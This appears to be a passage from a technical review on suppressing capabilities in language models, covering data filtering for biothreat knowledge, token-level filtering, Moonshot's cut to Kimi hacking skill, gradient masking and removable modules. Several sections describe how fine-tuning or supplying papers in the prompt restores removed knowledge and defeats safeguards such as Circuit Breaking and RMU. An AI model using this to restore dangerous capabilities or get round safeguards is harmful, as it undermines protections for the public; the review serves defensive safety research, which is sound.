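OpenAI's more recent *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) does not mention the rule, so it is unclear whether the 2025 wording still applies. It reports how well the safeguards block categories such as sexual content and hate, but gives no figures for artists' styles, so there is no published rate of successful refusals to judge the rule by.

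The card does explain why a refusal is poor evidence that a model lacks a style. A language model checks each request before it reaches the image generator, and a separate monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Either check can stop a picture without changing the image generator's weights. The developer would have to test the image generator without the checks to find out whether it has learned the style.

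### Why stored text and style can have different legal standing

In November 2025, a German court ruled that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained nine song lyrics in a reproducible form, and that this was reproduction under copyright law (*GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*). GEMA, which represents songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics. The order covers both the model and its outputs (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). German law allows some copying for text and data mining, but De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* reports that the court did not extend this exception to memorizing protected works. The ruling is not final, as the case is pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

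The ruling concerns particular lyrics, not a songwriter's general style. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that US copyright law protects an author's expression but not their style. Plot and characters fall between the two, because courts can find infringement when a work copies enough of them, even without repeating the wording. If a model recited Harrow's opening chapter, Harrow could point to the specific text it had copied. Harrow would have a much weaker claim against a new story with clipped dialogue and a chapter that ends on the weather, even if readers thought Harrow had written it.

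Style could still matter in a dispute about training. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that copying an author's books to fine-tune a model to imitate that author should not count as fair use, the US exception for some unlicensed copying, because the imitations could compete with the author's own books. They object to the copying done for training and the harm to the author's market, so their argument would apply even if the finished model never reproduced a sentence.

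## Controlling a narrow capability through its training data

Developers sometimes want to remove an ability, such as knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, rather than a book or a style. The obvious method is to delete text that teaches the ability from the training data. How well this works should depend on how many sources teach the ability and whether a model could work it out from everything else it has learned.

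Suppose a training set includes the private source code of a bank's payment system, a few thousand papers on how viruses adapt to new hosts, and millions of ordinary programs. A model can learn the names and quirks of the bank's internal functions only from the bank's code. Expert knowledge of the viruses comes from a small specialist literature in which many papers cover the same material. A model may not need any text about hacking to learn to break into an unfamiliar program, because if it understands programs well enough, it might work out how one fails.

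Deleting data should therefore work best for the bank's code and worst for hacking. Most of the evidence comes from specialist literatures.

### Filtering out a specialist literature

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, including text related to biological threats for some models and leaving it out for others. To avoid working with dangerous material, they tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions on related topics such as the genetics of viruses.

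The filter flags any training document that contains at least two technical terms from a list that a language model extracted from 24,453 biology documents. The strong version deletes every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, the weak version runs a small classifier on the flagged documents and keeps those classified as harmless, which reduced deletions in that stage to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

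Many WMDP-Bio questions can be answered from the options alone. The longest option is correct 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer this way. In a second test, they scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on the second test, with no noticeable loss of general ability.

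The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of threat-related text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred. One such safeguard, Circuit Breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal activations on an unwanted topic. It quickly wore off even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of threats. We would expect this if Circuit Breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents a model from acquiring it.

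A filtered model can still use the missing information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, showing that they could read and apply a biology text even though they lacked the facts. Adding Circuit Breaking to a filtered model prevented it from using the abstracts this way, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with abstracts in the prompt.

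### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter can do less damage to neighbouring topics if it works on individual tokens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping their knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the training loss skipped them, as goldfish loss does with some tokens. A stricter version also replaced the marked tokens with a placeholder, so the model never read them.

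At the same loss on medical text, filtering tokens harmed biology less than filtering whole documents. With the stricter version of token filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but did not do noticeably worse on biology or other subjects.

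This precision could also help suppress what is specific to a single source. For example, a review that quotes two lines of Harrow's novel could stay in the training data with only the quotation removed.

### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking ability was harder to remove from Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. As Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It tried to keep general coding skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

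| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The tasks are demanding. They use recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses.

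Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training still raised the score by 47.7 points, compared with 57.2 points with the data included, so removing it prevented only about a sixth of the gain.

According to Maier, Moonshot traced the rise in hacking ability to security content in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. If these had been the only causes, removing them should have brought the score back to about K3's level. Either the filter missed a lot of relevant material, or most of the gain came from general practice at coding and long tasks.

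The comparison can't distinguish these explanations. The model also started with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of K3 with further training. A cleaner test would filter the data from the beginning of pretraining, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology.

### Training a topic into removable parameters

Filtering depends on accurate labels, which are hard to get for billions of documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are targets. A developer must either delete a lot of harmless text or let some unwanted text through.

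Their alternative, Selective Gradient Masking, trains on all the text but steers the unwanted topic into reserved parameters. They tested it on a model with 254 million parameters and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the topic to remove. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which pass information between token positions, and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. Each article's label determines which parameters are active and which ones change:

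| Training text | Active parameters | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as another subject | General only | General only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For a biology article, the whole model makes the prediction, but the software sets the general parameters' gradients to zero before the update. For an article labelled as another subject, the software sets the reserved parameters to zero, so the general parameters learn to work without them. The simple gradient masking that failed for Ghosal and colleagues did not include this second rule. Shilov and colleagues applied it to only 10% of the non-biology text and treated the other 90% as unlabelled. After training, they deleted what the reserved parameters had learned by setting those parameters to zero.

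They compared the model trained with Selective Gradient Masking to two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Selective Gradient Masking left the model worse at predicting biology than either filter did. On the three neighbouring subjects, its loss was between those of the two filtered models. It therefore kept some knowledge of medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed, while learning less biology from those articles than the weakly filtered model did. The method also slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

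To test how thoroughly biology knowledge had been removed, the researchers retrained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it matched an ordinary model's loss on biology. One of the models had learned biology normally and then undergone RMU, a standard unlearning method.

| Method of removal | Biology tokens needed to regain the ability |
|---|---|
| RMU unlearning | 13 million |
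| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

The Wikipedia corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of the total). Retraining after Selective Gradient Masking took about two thirds of that amount, compared with about a tenth after RMU. Masking's small advantage over the weak filter may not come from better removal of biology, because the masked model was also slightly worse at general text. In a comparison that allowed for this, it recovered much like a weakly filtered model.

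Selective Gradient Masking also tolerates missing labels. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, but left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. The general parameters learned only about as much Spanish from these 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. This happened because, once labelled Spanish had trained the reserved parameters, unlabelled Spanish mostly changed those parameters too, an effect called absorption. Filtering would have removed only the labelled Spanish, so all 144 million unlabelled tokens would have had their full effect on the model.

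### One model with several removable topics

A developer may want to give virologists a model that knows virology and everyone else a model that doesn't. Filtering the training data requires a separate training run for each combination of topics. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method that needs only one run for all the combinations.

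GRAM adds several small MLPs, called modules, to each layer's main MLP, with one module per topic. For an input h, the layer's output is

E_core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …

where E_core is the main MLP, Eᵢ is the module for topic i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Unlike the experts in FlexOlmo, all the modules train together with the rest of the model.

When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module is on and training always updates it. Training updates the main MLP and the other shared parameters with a probability that the developer sets. A higher probability lets the shared parameters learn more from the papers but makes virology harder to remove later. When the model trains on general text, training always updates the shared parameters, and sometimes switches on a random module as well so that general performance doesn't depend on which modules are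 on. After training, the developer removes a topic by switching off its module.

Roland and colleagues measure what remains by comparing the model with an ordinary one trained on everything:

compute ratio = s(tested model's loss) / s(ordinary model's final loss)

Here s(ℓ) is the number of training steps the ordinary model needed to reach a loss of ℓ on the topic. Suppose its loss on virology was 2.8 after 20,000 steps and 2.5 when training ended after 100,000. If the GRAM model has a loss of 2.8 with its virology module off, its compute ratio is 0.2.

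Even perfect removal would not bring this ratio to zero, because general English ability also helps a model predict virology papers. In a small experiment on children's stories, a model trained without any stories about deadlines still had a compute ratio of 0.65 on them. GRAM had a ratio of 0.61 with its deadline module off. The right baseline is therefore the ratio of a model trained with the target data filtered out.

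In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model was trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp. Specialist text changed the shared parameters with probability 0.5. With at most one module on, GRAM closely matched five separately filtered models on general text, the topic it kept and the topics it removed. Training the five filtered models took five times as much computation as training GRAM.

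GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed half the labels, probably because of absorption. The average compute ratio on the removed topics was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. Small adapters trained separately on each topic also scored 0.85, although they had done about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete.

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and kept only virology. With both filtering and GRAM, the compute ratio on the removed topics fell as the models grew, while general ability stayed close to the ordinary model's. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, whereas larger models learn more that is specific to each topic. The two largest sizes had only one training run each. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters was well above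 the trend, which the researchers attribute to their training settings.

They tested relearning by fine-tuning every model on about 0.5 million tokens of each removed topic, regardless of model size. This test was much easier to withstand than the one Shilov and colleagues used. The fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of an unlearning method, but the sample was small, and its size relative to the training data shrank as the models grew.

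### From a topic to a single source

These experiments removed some topics and kept neighbouring ones. Removing the bank's code while keeping the ability to write payment software is a different task, because the source and the category share a topic.

Roland and colleagues chose Lisp to stand in for a niche or proprietary codebase, but Lisp is a whole programming language with many authors. Switching off the Lisp module removes part of what the model learned about Lisp in general, including the syntax that all Lisp programs share. To imitate a private codebase, the researchers would have to give one Lisp project its own module and leave the other projects in the general data. With that module off, the model should still write good Lisp but lose what it learned about the project's functions.

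This would work only if other sources also covered the topic. Under Selective Gradient Masking, text labelled for removal never changes the general parameters, so the best possible result is a model equivalent to one never trained on the source. If Harrow's novels contain a lesson about detective fiction that the other 49 authors' books don't, the resulting model will lack it. GRAM could keep some of those lessons by letting Harrow's novels change the shared parameters part of the time. But that rule doesn't distinguish a lesson about plotting from the name of the murderer, so either could end up in the shared parameters. As with Memorization Sinks, the general lesson is more likely to survive there if other authors' books reinforce it.

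Absorption could also become a problem when the target is Harrow. With virology, it is useful for unlabelled papers to train the virology module, because the developer wants to remove that knowledge too. But the unlabelled text most similar to Harrow's may include detective novels by other people. If these trained Harrow's module, deleting it would damage the model's competence in the whole genre. A developer using Selective Gradient Masking could avoid this by labelling the other 490 novels as text to keep, which would switch off Harrow's parameters while the model trained on them. The developer would still need to label reissues and long quotations as Harrow's, or leave them unlabelled and rely on absorption.

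A single source may also contain too little text to train a module. GRAM's main experiment used about 40 times as much text for each topic as Harrow's ten novels contain. The number of modules is another limit, since Roland and colleagues tested at most 20 topics, and only on children's stories. Protecting 50 authors separately would take 50 modules, each trained on far less text.

Some of the closest evidence on a single source comes from El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*. They trained a model to work normally with or without a secret key, which rearranges about 5% of its parameters by swapping attention heads and neurons between layers. They then fine-tuned only that 5%, with the key applied, on 400 invented biographies. The 180-million-parameter model recalled every fact with the key and none without it.

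So a model can keep one owner's facts apart from its general abilities. But the biographies are an easy case, because no other text contained the same facts and the public model did not need to learn anything general from them. In a detective novel, the same sentences contain both details specific to the book and material that a model could learn general abilities from.

The measurements would also have to change. If the other 49 authors teach detective fiction well, a model without Harrow should still predict Harrow's unseen novels fairly well. Its compute ratio on those novels might be close to 1 even after perfect removal, so a high ratio would not mean the method had failed. The baseline should again be a model trained without Harrow.

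### How a removed capability could come back

There is good reason for optimism about suppressing knowledge that a model cannot work out for itself. For example, a model cannot use programming skill alone to deduce the names the bank's engineers gave their functions. Restoring that knowledge requires the bank's code or text derived from it, which someone trying to restore it may have no way to get.

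For a specialist literature, the necessary text exists, but collecting it takes money and expertise. O'Brien and colleagues expect this to be a bigger obstacle than the cost of computation, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. The scaling results are encouraging because filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as they grew, both in Rathi and Radford's experiments and in the GRAM runs.

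Rathi and Radford's filtered models still became better at predicting medical text as training computation increased, though more slowly than the unfiltered ones. A large enough filtered model could therefore pass a level of ability that once seemed dangerous, even as it falls further behind unfiltered models. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be an example, because even with the security data removed, it solved more than twice as many hacking tasks as its predecessor.

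The relearning figures may also make removal look more durable than it is. Shilov and colleagues measured how much text a model needed to regain its average performance on all of biology, but a person with a particular goal may need only one procedure. O'Brien and colleagues' test with abstracts suggests that a single paper in the prompt could be enough for that. The two studies' retraining results also can't be compared directly, because the models differed greatly in size and the tests measured different things. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 305 million tokens of threat-related text, while the filtered Wikipedia models recovered after 85 to 92 million tokens of biology.

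Style is probably easier to restore after filtering than facts are. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. They tested another group's models and found that those trained on text filtered for toxicity were not consistently harder to retrain to write toxic text than unfiltered ones. An author's style may be more like such a tendency, since a model can learn it cheaply from that author's books alone, as in Chakrabarty and colleagues' reader study.

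The same problem could arise with the bank's code if part of it leaked. A model that had never seen the code but was good at programming might infer the system's conventions from a few files in its prompt. Keeping the code out of the training data would not remove the programming skill that makes this possible.
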